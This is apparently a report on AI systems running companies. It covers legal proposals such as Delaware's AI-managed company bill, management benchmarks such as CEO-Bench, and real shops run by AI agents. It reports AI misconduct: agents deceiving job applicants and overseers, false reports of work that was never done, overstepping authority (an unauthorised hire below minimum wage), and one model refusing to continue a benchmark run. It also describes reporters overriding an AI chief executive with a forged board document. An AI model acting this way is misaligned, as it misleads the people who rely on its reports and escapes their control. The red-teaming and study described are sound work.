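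Li answers several objections, including that human directors might give the AI's opinion too much weight and that a judge might protect a decision under the business judgment rule even though the AI's vote settled it. She proposes technical and procedural remedies, but Heminway remains unconvinced and writes that she would not suggest an AI colleague to the boards she serves on or advises. Heminway also asks how different Li's artificial fiduciaries would be from the public AI tools that directors already rely on. One difference is that a company would have to choose an artificial director openly and could keep a record of its votes, whereas a director can consult a chatbot in private.

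In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche argued that technology does not remove conflicts over who controls a company, because someone still has to choose the system and decide how to use it. This problem applies to all these schemes. The fallacy in the title is comparing flawed human directors with a perfect machine. Suppose a shareholder with 60% of the votes wants the company to buy his warehouse for £12 million. If he can choose the AI director's supplier and input data, he may get a favourable valuation that looks more neutral than approval from a director who is his friend.

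A controlling shareholder can choose friendly human directors as well, so this objection does not show that AI directors are worse. But it shows that rules on who appoints and renews the AI matter at least as much as how clever it is. Li's suggested renewal rules would help if they kept the decision away from the people the AI was supposed to check. Letting the minority shareholders choose the AI would be a stronger safeguard, though they might use it to pursue their own interests.

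In "Self-Driving Corporations?", John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expected AI to run subsidiaries before it ran whole corporate groups. For example, a car company might put 500 driverless taxis into a separate company and let an AI set fares, schedule repairs and buy replacements. They argued that the law would then need to control the goals of such companies in advance, and proposed compulsory insurance for the harm they cause. A subsidiary is a sensible place to start because the parent's human directors decide what it is for and can close it. But the parent also has a reason to move risky work there, since limited liability usually stops injured people from claiming against the parent's assets.

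### Delaware's bill

Delaware's proposal looks a lot like a self-driving subsidiary. State legislators asked the Delaware AI Commission for legislation by January 2026. State senator Stephanie Hansen told Delaware News that the plan would test agentic AI in corporate governance. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), drafted in June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Spotlight Delaware (2026) names corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz as the act's principal drafter.

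An AIC would have no board. Its manager would be an AI agent, which would have power to conduct the company's business within a stated purpose and would have to document every action in a signed record. The draft extends the word "person" to cover an AI agent acting as manager, which suggests that the drafters thought the existing definition was insufficient. The company would have exactly one member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware company, and that member would owe it duties of loyalty and care. The draft does not expressly place those duties on the AI, although general law might impose some of them because the manager is the company's agent.

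The draft mostly closes the loophole that Bayern found in the older LLC laws. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change that. One AIC cannot be the member of another, so two AICs cannot own each other. If a sole human member dies, the company has to wind up its affairs, so the software would not inherit it. But an ordinary LLC can be the member. If Bayern is right that such an LLC can exist without members, it could own an AIC with no human above either. The state's oversight committee would probably spot this in an application, and a later change of member would have to appear in a public filing.

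The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* described the AIC as an entity "with no human in charge". That is an overstatement if the member is a person or a company that people run. The member can change the AI's training or dissolve the company. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business itself until it names a replacement, which it must do within 30 days. The member also has to give the company's registered agent the name of a human representative. According to Spotlight Delaware, Zeberkiewicz said that the AI could file and defend lawsuits. Under the June text, however, only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name to enforce its rights, such as suing a customer who has not paid.

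The first AICs would operate in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its rules. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it. Applicants must be able to shut the AI down. An AIC could not be a bank, and it could test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, not an individual. Read literally, the draft would let an AI-run wholesaler take part but would bar an AI-run shop from selling to ordinary shoppers. This would protect consumers during the trial but leave the state with little evidence about how AI managers treat them.

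Because it is difficult to prove what a machine knew or meant, the draft presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. In return, the member is generally not liable for the AIC's debts and actions while the company has enough capital. The secretary of state would set the minimum capital, so the text alone does not show how much an injured business could recover.

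Supporters argue that companies already use AI agents for transactions and that someone must be legally responsible. In a Fortune commentary (2026), Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that a legal identity would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". But an ordinary company that uses an AI agent is already such a target, so this argument does not explain why the state needs a new one. The stronger reason for the AIC is that it would come with capital rules, a stated purpose and supervision, none of which an owner has to accept when putting an AI in charge of an ordinary LLC.

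The people promoting it also have their own interests. The Next Web pointed out that Nay's firm is building the programme and that Patibanda-Sanchez would run it. She told a meeting of the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", as Spotlight Delaware reported. Company taxes and fees already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. This is close to LoPucki's worry about states competing for registrations, although Delaware has so far proposed tighter rules for AICs than for ordinary LLCs.

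Outsiders would find it hard to judge the results. Records that participants gave the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and nobody could appeal against the committee's decisions on applications. The committee would have to publish a final report, but could choose how much to release before then. On 26 October, James Comer, chair of the US House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

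### Argentina, the Gulf and other American states

Argentina's government sent Congress a wider reform on 29 May 2026. It would replace the 1972 company law and add "automated companies" and DAOs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). According to El Cronista, the current law would need changing because it does not provide for a company without persons. One company can own another, but human beings have to represent the owner.

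Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June, where he faced objections about liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs. The debate then stalled, but Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* on 11 August that the government's allies had revived it. Later that month the government decided to amend the bill, with automated companies the main subject of the changes, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). A rival bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies, but its title includes "human responsibility".

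The government's proposal was still a bill in late September, when experts told the news agency EFE that it would make the country a "laboratory of artificial impunity". EFE's report, carried by ABC Color as *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), described the bill as granting legal personality to AI, whereas Muñoz describes a new kind of company. If the company is the legal person, its owners can replace the AI and keep the business, but if the AI itself were the person, it might own the business, and it would be much less clear who had the right to switch it off.

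The United Arab Emirates has chosen a more cautious role for AI in public bodies. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the ruler of Dubai, announced in June 2025 that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. An adviser without a vote does not need an exception to the rules on who can be a director.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have moved in the opposite direction from Delaware by passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws would not by themselves prevent an AI from managing an LLC, because the LLC is the legal person and the AI only makes its decisions. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further and bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. The ban would be hard to enforce against a company whose human manager signs whatever the AI proposes.

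## How well AI models manage a simulated company

In simulations from mid-2026, the best AI models sometimes turned $1 million into more than $20 million, but the same model could go bankrupt on its next attempt. Most models lost money, and a program that followed a few fixed rules beat nearly all of them. There are few comparisons with human managers, and the best known used a model from 2024.

A board would want some evidence of skill before it let an AI run even a small subsidiary. Simulations can provide it without putting anyone's job or pension at risk.

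### A start-up with no customers

The most detailed test is *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton University. An AI agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million in cash and no customers, and the score is the cash left at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

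The agent has 34 tools and can use them any number of times in each simulated week. It uses them to set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development and customer support, add computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. It can also write programs to search 19 tables of company data, for instance to see which advertisements brought in the customers who stayed.

NovaMind's potential customers fall into 26 groups, some of which the agent discovers only if it pays for market research. Each customer has a budget and a minimum quality they will accept at each price. Customers subscribe if the product is good enough for its price, and may cancel at a later billing date if it no longer is. The agent can't see these limits or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support requests and complaints on a simulated social network. Competitors also improve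 their products, which raises customers' expectations, and the economy goes through booms and slumps.

Fixed rules determine almost everything that happens in the simulation. Chen and colleagues chose this design to avoid a weakness of Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation of a vending-machine business, where a supplier played by a language model could reward unrealistic promises.

### Why a good decision can look bad at first

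Suppose the agent decides on day 100 to spend an extra $3,000 a day on advertising. The company starts paying at once. More people will probably consider subscribing, but their number also depends on the company's reputation, the season, the economy and how much of the market is still available. If sign-ups jump in the second week, the agent can't be sure the advertising caused the increase.

Suppose the campaign brings in 40 customers a day, each paying $25 every 30 days. Each customer costs $75 in advertising, so the company needs three payments to recover that cost. If half the customers leave at each renewal, the average customer pays twice and the company loses $25 on each. If a fifth leave, the average customer pays five times and the company gains $50 on each, before the cost of serving them. After 30 days, the company has spent $90,000 on advertising and the two cases still look almost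 identical.

The campaign can also fail by attracting too many people. New customers use computing capacity, and if the agent hasn't bought enough, the service gets worse for everyone. Existing customers then complain or cancel, the company's reputation falls, and the same advertising brings in fewer people. To avoid this, the agent has to pay for extra capacity before the customers arrive, which makes the company's early finances look even worse.

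According to the July revision of the paper, cash in the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30, then ended at $12.6 million. A board reviewing this manager after a month would have seen more than a third of the money gone, which could also have happened under a manager heading for bankruptcy.

### What the models earned

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. The first results, from June 2026, include these:

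| Manager | Bankruptcies in three runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | $27.8 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $21.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | $390,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | $98,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | $70,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | Bankrupt on day 324 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | Bankrupt on day 231 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | Bankrupt on day 226 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | Bankrupt on day 176 |
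| Grok 4.20 | 3 | Bankrupt on day 37 |
| Program with fixed rules | – | $15.8 million |

Twenty of the models' 30 runs ended in bankruptcy. Ranking models by their best run favors those with inconsistent results. GPT-5.5 ranks second although it went bankrupt twice. Opus 4.8 survived all three of its runs but made a profit in only one. Each model's three runs used the same random seed, a number that controls the simulation's chance events, so much of the spread between them probably came from the model's own decisions rather than market luck.

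GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs, but the three still average about $7 million, far more than Opus 4.7's best run. An investor with small stakes in a hundred such companies might therefore prefer GPT-5.5. A board, however, has only one company to hand over, and the company's staff and lenders would care a great deal about the risk of bankruptcy.

Three runs are too few to estimate a bankruptcy rate reliably. The best runs by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each cost only about $200 in model fees. At that price, a company could test a model in 30 simulated runs for about $6,000 before letting it make real decisions.

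Fable 5 at first looked much stronger than the table's leaders. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported Fable 5's best June run at $47.15 million, which put three models ahead of the fixed-rule program. But Fable 5 did not earn all of that alone. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the project page from June, notes that one of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 handled some requests in the other two.

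Fable 5's July result of $12.6 million is below the program's. A change in the rules may explain part of the fall. In one description, the simulator subtracts a penalty from a product's quality when a customer's plan allows too little use. In the paper's appendix, it instead scales down the customer's whole experience, so a plan that covers only a small part of what she needs is nearly worthless to her. Under the first, milder rule, a manager could save on computing by selling plans too small to be much use. The June results in the table therefore can't be compared directly with Fable 5's July result, and it is no longer clear that the best models beat the program.

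AI companies have also released stronger models since July, so these scores may understate what the best AI manager could do now.

### The program that beat most of them

The fixed-rule program charges $12, $25 or $55 a month, depending on the plan, and never changes its prices. It serves one group of customers, spending $6,000 a day to improve the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day to advertise to them. It adjusts computing capacity to recent use and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research and never negotiates.

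Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rule-based program on the same random seed and reported the best one. The program also bought its advertising on the most effective channel, which it looked up in the simulator's settings, while the AI agents had to discover that channel from sales data. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that any sensible set of rules would beat an AI manager. It does show that most models failed to find a strategy as good as the program's patient one, which spent eight times as much on the product as on advertising.

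Chen and colleagues also estimated that a manager could earn at most about $2.2 billion. They assumed that NovaMind wins and keeps all 26 customer groups, which would bring in $6.69 billion, and subtracted $2.16 billion in costs. They then multiplied the result by 0.49 to allow for cancellations, slow negotiations and delays in finding customers.

The estimate is very loose. It is based on a plan that starts all ten levels of research project on the first day, at a cost of $9.2 million, when the company has only $1 million. Chen and colleagues describe the figure as a rough measure of how much room for improvement remains, not as a workable strategy. The best models probably have a lot of room to improve, but it would be misleading to say that they achieved 1% of what a good chief executive could.

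### What the better managers did differently

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept trying new strategies as conditions changed. Opus 4.7 mostly reacted to setbacks by cutting spending, which kept the company in business for 500 days but left it with less than half its original money. The two leaders also directed almost 90% of their development spending at particular customer groups, compared with 10% for Kimi K2.6 and 43% for the remaining models. Targeting helps in the simulation because competitors copy general improvements faster than targeted ones.

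Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were also better at extracting information than the other models. Around day 77, Opus 4.8 wrote a small simulation to forecast cash under several scenarios, including a disaster. GPT-5.5 went through hundreds of failed sales to large customers to work out what they would have paid. Both put more of their advertising money into the best channel for each customer group than the other models did. Choosing at random among the five channels would have put 20% there, and most models put in less.

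Some of the other measures are cruder. Chen and colleagues judged how well models planned partly by how often they wrote "if" in their notes, and how quickly they adapted by when the word "competitor" first appeared. A model can write "if" often without planning. The accuracy of its cash forecasts is better evidence, because they can be checked against the actual balance later in the simulation. The stronger models made smaller forecasting errors over the first four weeks, but this doesn't prove that better forecasting caused their higher profits.

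Removing the competitors made the task much easier, which suggests that the models' main difficulty was adapting to a changing market. Length wasn't the only problem, because only GPT-5.5 made a profit even when Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days. SuanNi's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation* describes a similar pattern in YC-Bench, which gives each model $200,000 and eight employees. Three of the twelve models ended the year with a profit.

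Results also depend on the software around the model. The Princeton setup clears the record of an agent's actions every simulated week, keeping only its instructions and a file of its own notes. When the researchers ran the models inside the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex, the agents acted less often and earned less. The researchers suspect that instructions written for programming work caused this. A company buying an AI manager would therefore need to test the whole product, since a good score for the model inside it might not predict how well the product performs.

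### Moving money between business units

Two other tests have almost the same name. Turing's *CEO Bench* gives models departmental work from a fictional company's files, where the hard part is knowing which figures to trust. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a chief executive's job. It tested five models on moving capital between a company's business units, in 13 scenarios based on seven fictional companies.

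In each scenario, the model considers the views of four executives, the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, who each have private information and different priorities. The model then decides which units to take money from, which to give it to and how much to move. Fixed rules score the plan on how well it weighs the conflicting advice, whether it moves a suitable amount, whether it fits earlier decisions and whether it respects the company's limits. One model handles both the executives' views and the final decision, so there are no separate AI advisers who could argue back.

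One of the companies has large debts and enough cash for 8.2 months. Its marketing chief wants to move 20–25% of the capital, mostly to catch a fast-growing market for the company's platform. The finance chief warns that a big shift could alarm the lenders, and the technology chief says that the platform can't yet absorb more than six percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, in line with the marketing chief's proposal, and scored 54. Nemotron-9B moved only 6% and scored 61.

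Overall scores ranged from 64 to 74. All five models were better at producing plans that obeyed the rules than at judging how much to change. The most common fault was changing too little, which occurred in 21 of the 65 plans under the scoring rules. Dai and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them cautious in general.

The evidence for that is weak. The test used small or old models and ran each scenario once. Its results also depend heavily on what the designers thought was bold enough. In the example above, Gemma-4-27B moved 14% to the platform, more than twice what the technology chief said it could absorb, and scored 82, but Dai and colleagues criticised Claude 3.5 Haiku for exceeding the same limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the boldest of the five models in that scenario but the most timid in another, where it moved just 3% of the capital away from a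 growing unit after a shock shrank the unit's market by 35%.

The designers' preference for boldness draws partly on a McKinsey study of 1,600 companies, which found that companies that moved more of their capital between units over a decade created more value. Moving the money may not have caused their success, since a company with a promising new business has more reason to move money into it. Dai and colleagues also left a comparison with business students or executives for later work. Human chief executives might have been just as cautious in the same scenarios, or more so.

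### Comparisons with human managers

In 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge compared human players with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 344 participants were students at Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. They ran a car maker in a simulation of the American market that included shocks such as Covid-19. Each round offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players tried to raise the company's market value for as long as they could avoid being fired by a virtual board.

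GPT-4o outperformed the human players on profitability and market share but coped badly with unpredictable disruptions, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research human vs AI CEOs*. It pushed hard for growth while conditions were good and was then unprepared for a market shock. The virtual board dismissed it sooner than the leading students, who had kept more room to adapt. The bank executives who played made the same mistake and were also dismissed early, so the weakness isn't unique to AI.

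Whether GPT-4o was the better chief executive depends on how much one values early profit. One manager might double a car maker's profits for four years but leave it unable to survive a recession, while another might earn modest profits for ten years. Shareholders who sold in year four would prefer the first manager, but workers and lenders would probably prefer the second.

The human comparison group was also narrow. According to heise online, the researchers compared GPT-4o with the two best students and the two best managers. That is a demanding standard, but it is only four people, and the managers came from banking. The researchers had a commercial interest in the attention the game received, because it belonged to their own start-up, according to TechSpot's *Experiment shows AI can perform CEO job better*. The result is useful mainly as an early warning that good average performance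 can hide a weakness in a crisis.

In 2025, researchers from the business schools INSEAD and Wharton gave the same business case to human directors and to a group of AI agents that played directors, as *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes. The AI boards did better in both discussion and decision-making, according to the Institute of Directors' *Aye robot*.

Deciding a business case is a much weaker test of management than running a simulated company for 500 days. The case puts most of the relevant facts in writing, which suits a system that can read everything quickly. No company carried out either board's decision, so a well-argued mistake could have looked like good judgment. Real directors also learn things that never appear in the papers, such as that a divisional manager is about to resign.

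### What the simulations leave out

CEO-Bench omits legal compliance, security and fundraising, partly to keep each run affordable. It reduces the product to a single measure of quality because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing the product. The agent also has no tools for hiring or dismissing staff, so if it halves spending, it doesn't have to deal with a union, replace engineers who leave, or answer to a minister worried about job losses.

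Some of these omissions make the task harder. A founder whose cash had fallen to $626,000 might persuade investors to put in more, or borrow against payments due next week. NovaMind goes bankrupt as soon as it is a dollar short, even if thousands of customers are about to renew. A real company might therefore have survived some of the shortfalls that bankrupted NovaMind, although it would also have had to answer questions from investors, which the simulation leaves out.

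Final cash is also a poor measure of what a company is worth. In its best run, Opus 4.8 lost all its customers partway through and switched to cutting costs, while GPT-5.5 kept its customers throughout. Opus 4.8 scored higher, but a buyer might well have paid more for GPT-5.5's company.

A high score shows that a model can coordinate prices, advertising and product spending to improve a single measure when the effects of its decisions are delayed. This is part of a chief executive's job, so repeated bankruptcies are a good reason not to let a model control a budget. A high score is a weaker reason to let it do so, because NovaMind's agent never had to decide the company's purpose.

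## What happened when AI agents ran real businesses

Since 2025, AI agents have run office vending machines, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The vending machines lost money at first but later made a profit in most weeks. The gift shop, which has a lease and human staff, had not yet made a profit by August 2026, more than four months after it opened.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems for safety, helped set up all three. Real businesses involve things that CEO-Bench leaves out, such as employees, broken deliveries and customers who lie. But nobody has run the same shop with a human manager, so it is hard to tell how much the AI affected the results.

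### The first shop lost money

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, reordered goods and answered real customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails.

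After one employee jokingly asked Claudius for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It bought a large batch and sold it at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, though six cans sell online for $15. For a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

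Claudius gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, even though, as one of them pointed out, they made up "99%" of the customers. If a drink cost the shop $2.40 and normally sold for $3, the discount would turn a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Bringing them back was worse than the original mistake, because a board needs a manager to stick to the corrections it makes.

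On 31 March Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this. The episode did little damage in a shop the size of a fridge, but an agent in charge of a factory's contracts might have dropped a good supplier because of an imagined conversation.

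### What an AI chief executive changed

The second phase used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for purchases itself, so it had to check with a person first. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

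Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI agent named Seymour Cash with the title of CEO. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. In one message, Seymour set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, put revenue so far at $2,649.20 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. It also demanded CEO approval for every financial decision and a margin of at least 50%.

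Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which meant much of the generosity continued in other forms. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite Seymour, its chief executive.

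Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses, including eagerness to please. A supervisor that shares these weaknesses will often approve the mistakes it is supposed to catch. SKAI at Samruk-Kazyna carries the same risk. Seymour and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic gave Seymour stricter instructions. Another new agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom T-shirts and other merchandise. It was more useful than Seymour, which Anthropic attributes partly to Clothius's clearly separate job.

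Requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product helped more than the chief executive did. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each change. Anthropic's employees were also getting tired of haggling, so some of the fall in discounts may have happened because fewer people asked.

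People also had to rescue the agents from several bad decisions. Both agents were ready to accept an engineer's proposal for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, a member of staff persuaded Claudius that a whole department had backed one suggestion, and it ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the real chief executive. The experiment's organisers had to take back control.

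### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system for three weeks (Wilkins, *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*). The headline of Stern's (2025) article for the newspaper, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, put the loss at hundreds of dollars, but Toohey (2025) reported in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* that the machine finished more than $1,000 in the red.

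The reporters mostly got free goods by inventing rules. FlowingData quotes a passage in which the paper's director of data journalism told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule and had to stop charging. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero. NextDraft's *Bottom of the News* quotes another passage, in which Claudius ordered a live fish and gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes".

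Seymour's arrival solved the problem only briefly. The reporters produced an official-looking document, apparently written by AI, stating that the company's board had suspended Seymour's power to approve spending and halted all for-profit sales. Seymour discussed the document with Claudius and accepted it, and everything was free again.

These customers were trying to cause trouble, with Anthropic's approval, and people in an ordinary office would probably have treated the machine better. But the forged document matters more for companies than the free PlayStation. A chief executive has to obey the board, and an AI chief executive receives the board's orders as text that anyone can imitate. A human who received such a strange order would probably call the chair to check. Anthropic could have given Seymour a similar check, without needing a better model, by having it accept board decisions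 only through one secure channel.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed it running on Claude Fable 5.2 by December.

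Luna had much more authority than Claudius. It designed the brand, set the opening hours and prices, chose the stock and suppliers, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It managed the shop through email, a telephone line and security cameras. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compared Luna's role to a chief executive's. Andon Labs kept the lease and the power to step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

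Luna advertised for staff on the jobs site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Some applicants were computer science students who were curious about the project. Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience, as a sensible shop manager might have done.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. One employee told the newsletter Sources, in *What happens when AI runs a store*, that she learned Luna was an AI only near the end of her interview and found it jarring. Luna explained that mentioning it in the advertisement would put good applicants off. That prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding the information, because applicants who would rather not work for an AI have the most reason to know.

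Luna also made false claims about its own actions, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated incident-database entry that draws on NBC News. The shop's website, Andon Market, calls the shop "AI-owned" and lists Luna as "Owner", although Andon Labs holds the lease and an AI cannot own a shop under American law. A supplier who believed the website might not know whom to pursue over an unpaid bill.

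Some of Luna's mistakes were basic. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask someone to come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the extra 999 on the shop floor. When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it chose one in Afghanistan, apparently because of a location menu on the review site Yelp.

The Next Web also reports that two mental health researchers from a Boston hospital tried to buy two mugs at the shop in June. Customers normally pay by talking to Luna on a telephone there, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty was not authorised to take cash or any other payment. The researchers spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna over failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

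Andon Labs has released few figures about the shop's finances. Sources reported that Luna had spent about $13,000 by the end of the opening month. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported Luna's forecast of a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and the shop did not make a profit in that time. The tablet in KQED's December photograph shows an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If that is the cash left from the original $100,000, Luna had spent about $74,000 more than it earned in eight months, but it could equally be a sales figure.

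The shop's sales and its lack of profit are both weak evidence of how well Luna manages it. Many new gift shops lose money under human managers, and this one has been in the national news and draws some people who come only to see the AI. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening, Luna accepted that novelty would not sustain a three-year lease. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, could see no purpose for the shop except to publicise Andon Labs. If that is right, the publicity might still be worth a loss to the company.

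### The first dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that the AI manager Luna had fired an employee. As far as the company knew, this was the first time an AI manager had fired a human. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Accounts that treat the 17 shifts as absences are wrong, since The Next Web, Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* and Goryachev's *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* (2026) all describe late arrivals.

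Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Staff at Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, partly because Luna thought the employee should hear the news in a conversation.

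Saying that an AI fired someone is therefore a stretch. Luna did not raise the matter and had no legal power to end the contract. The question was also leading, because a manager asked to reread the attendance rules and reconsider a particular worker can guess the expected answer. A better test of Luna's judgment would be whether it noticed the lateness itself, or whether it would defend an employee whom Andon Labs wrongly wanted to remove.

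Accounts differ on how Luna had treated the employee before this. The Next Web reported that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months, while Goryachev wrote that it gave no warning. The difference matters for fairness because an employee who is late for months without consequences may reasonably think the rule no longer applies. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. He took this as a sign that AI managers need not be more ruthless than people, but Luna's leniency seems to have come at least partly from forgetting the policy.

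Luna's remaining staff had different opinions of it. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He said the dismissed colleague had been unreliable, and he was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. Ynet quoted workers who found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in spring 2026, with an agent named Mona in charge. Mona handled permit applications in Swedish and ordered supplies, while people made the coffee. To hire baristas, Mona advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by telephone and made the offers. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, which is some evidence that an AI can run a workplace legally, at least with a company behind it.

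Mona was worse at predicting what would happen in a kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, it also bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

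The baristas knew the café had no stove because they worked there. Human head offices make similar mistakes about distant branches, and they depend on staff who are willing to object. Mona's staff were willing, perhaps because mocking an AI is less risky than mocking a human boss. But they seem to have objected after the eggs arrived, and the café would have saved money if Mona had asked them before ordering.

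### Reports of work that nobody had done

Mona's staff could see the eggs, but mistakes are harder to spot when an agent's work consists mainly of messages and reports. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which AI agents held the executive posts and did nearly all the other jobs. Ratliff remained as the human founder, and the sums involved were small. By his account, the agent serving as chief technology officer phoned him and falsely reported that user tests were finished and that performance on mobile phones had improved. The software then saved a summary of the call in the agent's memory, so the agent could later treat the false claims as fact.

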